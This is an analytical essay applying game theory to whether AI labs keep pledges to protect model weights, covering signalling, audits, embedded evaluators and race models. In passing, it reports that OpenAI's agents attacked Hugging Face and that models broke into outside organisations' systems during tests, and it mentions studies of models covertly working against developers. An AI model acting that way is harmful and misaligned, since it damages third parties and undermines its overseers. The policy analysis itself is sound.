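| **Assurance game, note before choice** | 95% | 86% |
| **Assurance game, sender chooses before writing** | 82% | 38% |
| **Assurance game, no notes** | – | 16% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma, note before choice** | 79% | 2% |

Promises were informative when senders made them before choosing what to do. About 94% of senders who promised to cooperate did so, and this rate varied little with how risky cooperation was. In one version with a trust threshold of 2/3, the same as in the labs' common example, both players cooperated in 84% of pairs with notes and 21% of pairs without them.

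Promises were much less reliable when senders made them after choosing. Some groups cooperated almost all the time and others almost never, and on the strictest statistical test the results did not differ significantly from those without notes. Joseph Farrell had suggested in 1988 that the order might matter. Once the sender has chosen, a promise can no longer influence that choice and can only report it, perhaps falsely. A lab that signs a security pledge after setting its budget may be closer to this situation.

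*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, by Clark, Kay and Sefton, is less encouraging. It found that agreements were fragile when each player strictly preferred the other to cooperate, as Aumann had argued. According to Charness, players in that experiment promised to cooperate 81% of the time but did so only 42% of the time, compared with 19% without messages. Both players sent messages at the same time, as labs do when they sign a joint declaration. When Charness used the same payoffs with a message from only one player, both cooperated in 84% of pairs, though he could not say whether the number of messages explained the difference.

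Two-way messages worked well in an earlier experiment by Cooper and colleagues, in which a defector earned the same whether the other player cooperated or defected (T = P). In the later rounds, both players cooperated in 90% of pairs when both sent messages and in 53% when only one did. The result also fits Aumann's reasoning, since a player who planned to defect had nothing to gain from a false promise.

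The players in Charness's experiment knew which game they were in, but labs may not. In the prisoner's dilemma sessions, too, most senders promised to cooperate, but only about one in ten of them did. A lab therefore can't tell from a rival's promise alone which of the two games the rival is playing.

### A first step that a cheater would not take

A lab can also try to reveal its motives through a costly signal, an act that a lab willing to keep its pledge would take and a lab planning to cheat would avoid. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, studied how states can build trust this way and applied his theory to Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts at reassurance at the end of the Cold War. His central result is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

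In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) set out a two-round version of Kydd's model. Each player has either assurance or dilemma payoffs and doesn't know which the other has. The stakes in the first round are a fraction or multiple of those in the second. Each player sees what the other did in the first round before choosing again.

We can use the common numbers to see why the size of the first round matters. Suppose each lab thinks there is only a 40% chance that its rival is an assurance-type lab, so without a signal it should cut corners. Suppose also that a lab which keeps its pledge in the first round convinces its rival that it is that type. The table gives a lab's expected total payoff over both rounds if its rival behaves according to type.

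| First-round stakes (second round = 1) | Assurance-type lab: keeps / cuts corners | Dilemma-type lab: pretends / cuts corners | Who keeps in the first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 3.60 / 3.20 | 4.00 / 3.60 | Both types |
| **0.8** | 4.08 / 3.92 | 4.48 / 4.56 | Only the assurance type |
| **1.2** | 4.72 / 4.88 | 5.12 / 5.84 | Neither type |

For example, if the stakes are 0.8, an assurance-type lab that keeps its pledge expects 0.8 × 0.4 × 4 = 1.28 from the first round. In the second round, it has a 40% chance of getting 4 and a 60% chance of getting 2, so it expects 2.8. Its expected total is 4.08.

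Keeping a pledge shows which type a lab is only if the first step is neither too small nor too big. If the step is too small, a dilemma-type lab will also take it, to exploit its rival later. If it is too big, even an assurance-type lab won't risk it.

Whether a first step of the right size exists depends on the payoffs. Kydd concluded that players can always find one, however little they trust each other, but with the common numbers none exists if the chance of an assurance-type rival is below 2/7, or about 29%. Winning a rival's trust raises a dilemma-type lab's payoff from 2 to 5 but an assurance-type lab's only from 2 to 4, so the dilemma-type lab has more to gain from looking honest. In the payoffs that Yoder and Haynes use, both types gain the same amount from being trusted.

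Yoder and Haynes also tested the model in a laboratory. As Kydd predicted, players with assurance payoffs identified each other best at intermediate stakes. But they cooperated much less often than the model predicted, and did worse when they started with little trust. Labs that already suspect each other may therefore find it harder to build trust than the theory suggests.

### Would a cheating lab avoid the signal?

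The most obvious costly signal for a lab is to pay outsiders to test its security and publish the results. The fee alone would not show which type of lab is paying it. A rival's trust is worth 3 to a dilemma-type lab, which would cheat, and only 2 to an assurance-type lab, so any fee high enough to deter the first would also deter the second. To tell them apart, the test has to be harder for the dilemma-type lab to pass.

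Let v be the chance that the test exposes a lab that cuts corners, and suppose that an honest lab always passes. If the rival is an assurance-type lab that trusts only labs that pass, then before subtracting the cost of the test, a corner-cutting lab expects to gain 3(1 − v) from taking it and an honest lab gains 2. For the test to separate the two types, its total cost, including staff time, must lie between these amounts. If the test exposes 90% of corner-cutting labs, any cost between 0.3 and 2 works. If it exposes half, the cost must be between 1.5 and 2. If it exposes fewer than a third, no cost works.

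A cheating lab might raise its chance of passing by choosing a lenient tester, leaving its weakest systems out of the test, or tightening security for the week of the visit. It could also commission several tests and publish only the best result. A test is therefore a stronger signal if the lab announces the tester and scope in advance and lets the tester publish the result. Anthropic and OpenAI admitted outside assessors in 2026, but this reveals little about how they secure their weights unless the assessors examine that security too.

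Other acts could also serve as signals, with different weaknesses:

| Act | Why it may cost a cheating lab more | How a cheating lab might still do it |
|---|---|---|
| **Delaying a model until the promised security is ready** | It may value a head start more | It may have another reason to delay, such as a fault in the model |
| **Promising to compensate customers if weights are stolen** | It expects more thefts | It may expect to conceal a theft or dispute the claim |
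| **Letting few employees reach the weights** | It loses some of the speed it hoped to gain | It may grant exceptions that outsiders can't see |

A plain statement can also become a costly signal if other people act on it. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* argues that leaders can reveal their intentions simply by stating them, if markets make costly enough adjustments in the expectation that the leaders will cooperate. A security pledge might work similarly if it led customers to move sensitive work to a lab, and the lab would suffer if those customers found that it had cheated.

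A lab's refusal to take a test can also be informative. In their 2011 article, Baliga and Sjöström considered a country that can let in weapons inspectors whom it cannot fool. If the country's opponent would attack only out of fear of its weapons, an unarmed country should let the inspectors in, so refusing suggests that a country is armed. By the same reasoning, a lab that refuses a cheap and reliable test probably has something to hide.

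A lab that has reached SL3 might reassure its rivals by saying so, but it would also be telling foreign intelligence services that they could probably break in. Its silence could therefore be a precaution rather than a sign of cheating. Disclosing only whether a lab meets its pledged standard would help thieves less than a full report would, although a fail would still point them to an easy target.

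## What labs can see of each other's security

So far, each lab has chosen without seeing the other's choice. Suppose instead that A chooses first, and B sees whether A has kept its pledge before choosing. Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, which starts with the last move. They work out B's best reply to each of A's options, then find which option leaves A better off given those replies.

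| | B's reply in the assurance game | A's payoff | B's reply in the prisoner's dilemma | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | Keeps (4 instead of 3) | 4 | Cuts corners (5 instead of 4) | 0 |
| **A cuts corners** | Cuts corners (2 instead of 0) | 2 | Cuts corners (2 instead of 0) | 2 |

In the assurance game, A gets 4 by keeping its pledge and 2 by cutting corners, so it keeps the pledge and B does too. B no longer has to guess what A has done, and A knows this, so fear alone can't lead both labs to cut corners. In the prisoner's dilemma, B cuts corners whatever A does, so A cuts corners too and both get 2, as before. Seeing a rival's choice helps in a prisoner's dilemma only if the labs will face the same choice again and can punish each other for cutting corners.

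The same change helps when A is unsure of B's type. When the labs chose at the same time, A needed at least a 2/3 chance that B would keep its pledge, and even an assurance-type B might cut corners because it doubted A. If B can see A's choice, it has no such doubt. A also can't get 3 by cheating alone, because B would see it and cut corners too. Cutting corners therefore gives A a certain 2, while keeping its pledge gives A an expected payoff of 4 times the chance that B is an assurance-type lab, so A keeps its pledge if that chance is at least 1/2.

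A's pledge can be worth keeping even if B sees A's security imperfectly. Suppose B follows only if A's evidence convinces it, and a careless A can never produce convincing evidence. If B is certainly an assurance-type lab, A should keep its pledge as long as the evidence convinces B at least half the time. But if there is only an 80% chance that B is an assurance-type lab, and a 60% chance that the evidence convinces it, the probability that B follows is 48%. A then expects 1.92 from keeping its pledge, slightly less than the 2 it gets by cutting corners.

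A must also be unable to reverse its choice quietly after B has followed. Otherwise it has not really moved first.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026) models a similar problem, in which firms decide when to stop advancing a dangerous technology. If the risk of disaster is high enough relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop. When firms can monitor each other only imperfectly, the result is a war of attrition, in which each firm holds out in the hope that its rivals will give way first.

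### Why security is hard to see

Rivals can't reliably judge a lab's security by whether its weights have been stolen, because the lab itself may not know. Copying a file leaves the original in place. During tests in the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of outside organisations, and according to PYMNTS, some of those organisations never noticed.

A rival would learn little about a lab's security even from a reliable record of thefts. Suppose a well-guarded lab has a 10% chance of losing its weights in a given year, a careless lab has a 40% chance, and half of all thefts become public. A rival that is initially 50% sure a lab is well guarded should be only 54% sure after a year without a reported theft. If every theft became public, it should be 60% sure, which is still below the 2/3 threshold in the common assurance game. With half of thefts reported,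 even four years without a report would leave the rival just under the threshold.

Auditors can inspect a lab's defences directly, but their findings often stay private. PYMNTS pointed out that the White House Accord does not require companies to publish them. When an outside evaluator does publish, the lab may control the text. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, released an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post.

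Labs have a legitimate reason for some of this secrecy, since describing their defences in full would also help thieves. A lab can therefore rarely prove that it has kept a security pledge by publishing the evidence.

### Security levels as a yardstick

RAND's five security levels offer a way to describe a lab's protection without describing its defences. Each level corresponds to the most capable attacker that the lab could probably stop:

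| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| **SL1** | Amateurs |
| **SL2** | Professional criminals looking for an easy target |
| **SL3** | Organised cybercrime groups and disloyal insiders |
| **SL4** | Routine operations by the world's most capable state hackers |
| **SL5** | Operations to which those states give top priority |

If two labs both pledged SL3, each would know what it was asking of the other, which the wording of 2023 left open.

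But the levels describe a result, and a lab can't prove it has achieved that result by completing a checklist. It might restrict access, monitor its network and vet its staff, yet leave one gap that a competent criminal would find. The most direct check is to hire people to attack the lab. A good commercial team can imitate a criminal gang fairly well, but it can't reproduce the secret tools and patience of a major intelligence service. A rival can therefore have some confidence in a lab's claim to have reached SL2 or SL3, but much less in a claim to have reached SL5.

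### How companies scored on the 2023 commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure from outside whether companies had kept their commitments. They covered all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024.

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company scored 1 on an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator required, and 0 otherwise. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count. The researchers searched for documents by hand and used an AI search tool to find more. Two of them independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 75.6%, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

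The companies scored 53.3% on average. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places.

The protection of model weights had the worst score of the eight commitments. It had three indicators:

- The company describes its cybersecurity practices for model weights.
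- It has a programme to detect insider threats.
- It limits access to weights to the staff who need it.

Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on all three. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, meeting two each. Only Anthropic reported an insider-risk programme, while OpenAI and Microsoft described secure research environments and access controls.

Wang and colleagues report an average of 17% for this commitment in their abstract but 22.9% in their results. The lower figure fits the company scores. Since 11 companies scored zero and the other five met at most two of the three indicators, the average can't be higher than about 21%.

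These scores measure disclosure more than security. A zero means the search found no adequate public evidence. The company may have done nothing, or it may have acted and not disclosed it. The companies had promised to report publicly on their models' abilities and limits, but not to publish how they protect weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that companies might stay silent for security reasons, and that too much openness could weaken the protection.

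Some of the 16 companies also had few model weights to protect. Wang and colleagues noted that the commitments gave companies with very different businesses the same duties, including some companies that mostly do not develop models. A zero for such a company is weak evidence of whether a frontier lab keeps its pledge.

A good score can also mislead, because it rests on the company's own description. A lab that described impressive access controls in public and then ignored them would still score 1. Security concerns don't fully excuse companies that disclose little, though. Wang and colleagues argued that since at least one company met each of the three indicators, others could probably disclose more without helping thieves. They recommended that future commitments state what evidence would count as compliance and require companies to report, perhaps six months later, on what they had done.

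### The promise of embedded evaluators

A lab that can't safely publish evidence of its security can still show that evidence to someone its rivals trust. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outsiders examine their work more closely, though those promises covered AI safety in general.

In July, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that they initially had two days on site and eventually six. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

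On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to improve its models more slowly. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also argued for embedding outside evaluators in the leading labs and named METR as a suitable one. Anthropic pledged to admit such evaluators and give them the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day that OpenAI would also admit them, with "employee-like access".

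Ten days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. The company wanted time to fix any problems before assessors published them. This delay is reasonable for a security flaw, since early publication would help attackers, but it also lets a lab fix a broken promise before its rivals hear of it.

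On 29 September, Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models might secretly work against their developers, argued that external evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem had arisen much earlier in development.

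OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November. The four assessors have different tasks and terms, which the following table compiles from Mother Jones, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms and limits |
|---|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they can speak to |
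| **Goodfire** | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some |
| **METR** | Bad behaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and probably its monitoring too | It sets its own priorities within that run, but the scope is narrower than it had proposed |
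| **Transluce** | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | It can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Critics quickly compared these terms with Altman's words. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee not on the approved list approached Apollo Research, Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

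Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators in the Hugging Face investigation, called Altman's phrase an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. Korbak was well informed, but he was not a neutral observer, because OpenAI had recently fired him and two other safety employees. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act without compulsion, but concluded that the agreements fell short of the pledge. He noticed that OpenAI had presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and had not mentioned Altman's promise.

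OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. The company also said, according to Boise State Public Radio, that assessors could ask to speak to employees who were not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors would have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The critics have the better argument about the wording, because the assessors, unlike ordinary employees, need prior approval to talk to staff and can't read what staff write to each other. But OpenAI described the agreements as a first phase, so it may still meet the promise later. Meanwhile, a rival would have to judge for itself how far OpenAI has kept the promise, as is common when a pledge doesn't define its terms.

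### Who decides what outsiders can publish

Assessors' access is useful to rival labs only if the assessors can report what they find. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the organisation's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. Apollo Research plans two public reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can then explain how the gaps affect its conclusions.

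The rules are stricter for what employees tell the assessors. Apollo Research may publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so. These terms give OpenAI considerable control over the evidence but make it harder for the company to hide its use of that control.

METR worked under similar terms at Anthropic from mid-August to late October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Its full report was about 100 pages long.

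The public saw much less. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says the missing material included an analysis of what might slow further progress.

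According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster. METR said that the public now had to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal. McCandlish also stressed that this project had begun earlier and was separate from the embedded evaluators that Anthropic had promised in September.

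METR contradicted Anthropic despite the redactions. It had seen both the public and private versions of the company's August risk report, and said that the public one understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought that those models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. With its access, METR had reached a more worrying conclusion than readers could have drawn from the public report.

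For a security pledge, a trustworthy verdict on whether a lab has complied would be almost enough. In the sequential game, B needs to know whether A has kept its pledge, but not how A's network is laid out. Suppose B is 50% sure that A has kept its pledge, and an assessor passes every lab that has kept its pledge but catches only half of those that have not. After a pass, B should be 2/3 sure of A, which is exactly the trust threshold. B would thus learn more from one mediocre inspection than from four years without a reported theft.

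The calculation assumes that B trusts the assessor. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but the companies it examines provide access and free use of their models. An assessor that needs a lab's permission to evaluate it again may hesitate to embarrass the lab, so B may give the assessor's verdict less weight.

### Why these assessments say little about model weights

None of the four OpenAI assessments, as the companies describe them, tests whether a thief could steal model weights. Three concern how models behave or whether OpenAI's tests and monitoring would catch bad behaviour, and Goodfire's concerns what happens inside models during training. METR's work at Anthropic was about the pace of research. An assessor with access to source code or monitoring records might find a security weakness, but only by chance.

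A security assessment would need different access. Assessors would examine who can copy the weights, check whether alarms work and try to break in, and they could do much of this without studying how a model behaves. Giving them any access to the weights would also be risky, because each outsider with access is another potential insider threat. OpenAI's protocols for its current assessors include a secure on-site environment, which suggests that the company has considered this risk.

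If an assessor reported on a lab's security, the lab would have a stronger case for redactions than Anthropic had in November, when it mainly worried that competitors would copy its methods. Rivals would probably learn little more than whether the lab passed and what the assessor was able to examine.

### When knowing a rival's strength makes things worse

Anthropic's rivals could learn a good deal from METR's report about how fast the company was advancing, but nothing about how well it protected its weights. Seeing that a rival keeps its security pledge helps a lab in an assurance game keep its own, but the lab may be tempted to skimp on security if it sees how capable the rival is.

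Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, found this second effect in a model of teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability x, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ. Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, x − s, wins, so taking precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

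A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team builds a safe AI, where e is enmity. If e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and if e = 0, it does not mind who wins. A high µ means that skill matters more than corner-cutting, because a team can gain at most 1 point by abandoning safety.

The safety of the winner depends on what the teams know:

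- If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, every team chooses s = µ/(en).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams take more risk.
- If every team knows every capability, the strongest team wins with s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second.

In each case, a result above 1 means complete safety.

An example shows why full knowledge can be dangerous. Suppose e = 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by choosing slightly less than 0.3. That would give it almost a 30% chance of building a safe AI, which it prefers to the leader's success. The leader therefore has to lower its safety to 0.2, where the second team gains nothing by undercutting it, and the race carries an 80% risk of disaster. If the lead were 1 or more, the leader could be completely safe.

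The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| | No capabilities known | Each knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| **e = 1, µ = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **e = 1, µ = 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **e = 0.5, µ = 1** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **e = 0.5, µ = 2** | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to it, since they knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. Today's labs constantly test their own models, so the comparison between the last two columns is more relevant to them. Public knowledge is usually the more dangerous of the two, except in the third row, where enmity is low and corner-cutting matters a great deal. There, teams that know only their own strength take more risks than teams that also know their rivals'.

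### The case for openness about capabilities

In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) argued that the danger of public information depends on two extreme assumptions. One is that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. The other is that only the winner's carelessness can cause a disaster.

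Their model has two players, which could be firms or states, and chance partly determines who wins. A parameter called decisiveness determines how much a small lead in performance improves a player's chance of winning. Armstrong and colleagues' race is the limiting case in which decisiveness is infinite. A disaster in the newer model affects both players, and its probability depends on a weighted combination of the winner's and the loser's safety investments.

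Revealing capabilities has two opposing effects. Players who learn that they are far apart compete less, because the one behind has little chance of catching up and the leader has little to fear. Players who learn that they are close may cut corners to get ahead. Emery and colleagues found that the second effect is stronger only when the race is highly decisive. In less decisive races, a small advantage is worth less, and public information is generally safer than private.

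Emery and colleagues gave the Manhattan Project as a historical example of the danger of not knowing a rival's progress. The physicist Edward Teller feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged a delay for more calculations. His colleagues showed that this was improbable, but some worry remained until after the first test. Emery and colleagues attributed the decision to continue partly to American uncertainty about Germany's progress on its own bomb.

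The draft also found that races become more dangerous when overall safety depends more on the loser. Losers tend to be less capable and cut more corners, and each player is tempted to rely on the other's precautions. Protecting model weights is similar, since a thief can steal from the second-place lab as well as from the leader.

Both models are about the safety of the AI itself, so applying them to stolen weights is an inference, but labs can move faster by neglecting either safety or security. If AI companies will compete indefinitely, as Askell and colleagues suggested, a small lead matters little, and openness about capabilities may do more good than harm. If labs believe that the first to build a much more powerful AI will win permanently, a report that two of them are almost level could raise the temptation payoff, T, enough to turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

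METR's findings on Anthropic could make rivals either more or less likely to cut corners on security. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that the acceleration came from unreleased internal models, so rivals could not have measured it from the company's public products. A rival far behind might conclude that cutting corners would no longer help it catch up. One that had thought itself comfortably ahead might find that it had a close competitor and less time to spend on security.

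A lab can't always show that it is complying without revealing its capabilities. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both link their security measures to what their models can do. If either announced a move to a higher security level, its rivals could guess that its newest model had crossed a danger threshold or was close to one. A lab that promised the same level for all its frontier models would avoid this problem, because an assessor could regularly confirm the level without hinting at how powerful the latest model was.

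## Repeated dealings and the threat of retaliation

Labs repeatedly decide how much to spend on security. A lab that keeps its pledge this year can abandon it next year if its rival cheats, and the rival may lose more from this than it gained by cheating. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, the threat of retaliation can therefore give a lab a selfish reason to keep its pledge.

### How strong the threat has to be

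The harshest simple threat is grim trigger, a strategy in which both labs keep their pledges until a shortfall comes to light, then both cut corners for the rest of the race. Whether this deters cheating depends partly on the detection probability, q, the chance that a shortfall comes to light in the period when it occurs. It also depends on the continuation factor, δ, the weight a lab gives to the next period, which reflects both the lab's impatience and the chance that the race ends first. If a lab values next year's payoff at 95% of this year's and sees a 10% chance that the race will end in between, δ is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855.

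A lab that cheats for one period gains T − R at once. With probability q its rival finds out, and from the next period on the lab gets P instead of R. Losing R − P in every later period costs it

(R − P)(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = (R − P)δ / (1 − δ)

The threat works if q times this loss is at least as large as the gain, which means that

qδ / (1 − δ) ≥ (T − R) / (R − P)

In the labs' prisoner's dilemma, the right side is (5 − 4) / (4 − 2) = 1/2. The detection probability they need depends on δ:

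| Continuation factor (δ) | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Below 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lowest q that deters cheating** | 3% | 6% | 13% | 50% | None is enough |

A patient lab in a long race will keep its pledge even if its rival has only a small chance of catching it cheating. This is encouraging because outsiders can see little of a lab's security. Getting away with cheating once gives a lab no more reason to cheat again, because it faces the same choice as before.

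The length of a period matters too. If rivals learn about each other's security only from a yearly inspection, a lab that cheats keeps its advantage for a year before anyone can respond. In a fast-moving industry, a lab may give next year much less weight than 0.9.

### Why labs would still need to trust each other

Even if the condition holds, both labs may cut corners from the start, since a lab gains nothing by keeping its pledge against a rival that will never keep its own. Suppose each lab chooses one plan for the whole race, either grim trigger or always cutting corners. The next table gives a lab's total payoff when δ = 0.9.

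| Detection probability | Both follow grim trigger (R) | It alone always cuts corners (T) | Both always cut corners (P) | It alone follows grim trigger (S) | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 40 | 23.0 | 20 | 18.0 | 11% |
| **50%** | 40 | 25.5 | 20 | 16.4 | 20% |
| **10%** | 40 | 35.8 | 20 | 9.5 | 71% |
| **5%** | 40 | 40.7 | 20 | 6.2 | None is enough |

In the first three rows, R is higher than T, so repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If labs always detect a shortfall, cooperating is worthwhile for a lab when there is at least an 11% chance that its rival will cooperate. At 10% detection, the threat of retaliation still satisfies the condition, but that chance must be at least 71%. A pledge backed by a barely adequate threat can therefore fail just because the labs don't trust each other.

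### RAND's repeated model and the end of the race

The threat of retaliation deters cheating only if there is a later round in which to retaliate. If both labs know which round is the last, both will cheat in it. Since they will cheat in the last round anyway, they have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Cooperation can survive only if the labs do not know exactly when the race will end.

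Abraham and colleagues added such an uncertain ending to their model of two countries racing to AGI. In each round, each country chooses a baseline or accelerated pace. With probability p, AGI does not arrive, and the countries collect an interim return and play again. With probability 1 − p, AGI arrives, they receive the payoffs of the one-shot model, and the game ends. Here p serves as δ.

The interim return is C for each country if both stay at the baseline pace and D if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it gets F and the other gets E. Under grim trigger, their condition for restraint can be arranged as

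p[c + (C − D)p / (1 − p)] > (1 − p)[(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] + p(F − C)

The left side is what a country expects to lose later if it accelerates now and both countries then accelerate permanently. The right side is what it gains in the current round by accelerating.

This example uses the interim returns from the labs' prisoner's dilemma (C = 4, D = 2, F = 5 and E = 0), with B = 2, x = 0.25 and c = 1. The value of developing AGI first, A, is either 10, as in the earlier example, or 42.

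| Chance that AGI arrives in a round | Later loss | Immediate gain if A = 10 | Immediate gain if A = 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 17.1 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| **40%** | 2.4 | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| **70%** | 0.6 | 1.0 | 6.6 |

At 10%, the threat of retaliation works for either prize. At 40% it works only for the smaller prize, and at 70% it works for neither. When the race is near its end, a country that accelerates will probably face few rounds of punishment. If the prize is large, the country also gains more by accelerating, because the current round is more likely to decide who wins.

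A security pledge could fail for the same reason if the labs believed that one of them was about to win for good, even if security became no more expensive or harder to check. METR's report on Anthropic's acceleration could lower δ at rival labs if they took it as a sign that the race would soon end. If AI companies instead compete indefinitely, as Askell and colleagues thought possible, δ depends mainly on their patience.

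Abraham and colleagues assumed a constant chance of AGI in every round, but acknowledged that it might grow as knowledge accumulates. If both labs knew the date after which the threat of retaliation would no longer work, cooperation would unravel backwards from that date too. Uncertainty about the date could help them cooperate longer.

A simpler version of the RAND model does not rely on threats. Each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives, and restraint is stable if C exceeds F by a large enough margin. With A = 10 and a 10% chance of AGI in each round, a margin of just over 0.11 is sufficient. For labs, this would mean earning slightly more each year by keeping the pledge than by being the only one to cheat.

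The length of the race also mattered in the simulations in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). As in the simulations by Cimpeanu and colleagues, successful strategies spread and unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. An unsafe developer loses everything it has earned if a disaster happens. Some developers use a conditional strategy, starting out safe and then copying the rival's previous choice.

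When the risk of disaster was 60%, unsafe developers took over in short races, while safe and conditional developers took over in very long ones. In a short race, a conditional developer responds only after its rival's first unsafe step, which gives the rival a lead it keeps to the finish. In a long race, the income earned along the way matters more than the final prize, so a developer has more to lose if its rival stops being safe.

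### False alarms

Grim trigger does harm only if an honest lab appears to have cheated. This could happen if a capable state broke into a lab that had kept a pledge of SL3, since that level is not meant to stop such an attacker. Rivals that heard of the theft might not know whether the lab had neglected its defences.

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies the same problem in cartels. In its model, firms agree to restrict output to keep the price high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce, and the price falls if someone cheats but also if demand is weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time before restricting output again.

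In equilibrium no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows this, but weak demand still sets off price wars. The firms can't ignore a low price just because no one has cheated. If they did, a firm could cheat without setting off a price war, and restricting output would no longer be in its interest.

Green and Porter illustrated this with an industry where any normal week has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, which sets off a ten-week price war. Its firms would have about one price war a year even if none of them ever cheated. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s, an industry the two economists thought fitted their model well.

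Publicly reported thefts would be a poor trigger for retaliation between labs. In the earlier figures, a well-guarded lab has a 10% chance of losing its weights in a year, a careless one has a 40% chance, and half of all thefts become public. Suppose both labs cut corners for a fixed number of years whenever either suffers a publicly known theft. The chance of triggering this in a given year is about 10% if both have kept their pledges and 24% if one has cheated.

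With δ = 0.9, each punishment would have to last at least nine years to deter cheating. In a long enough race, two honest labs would spend almost half the time punishing each other. Their average payoff, with later years counting for less, would be 3.3 instead of 4.

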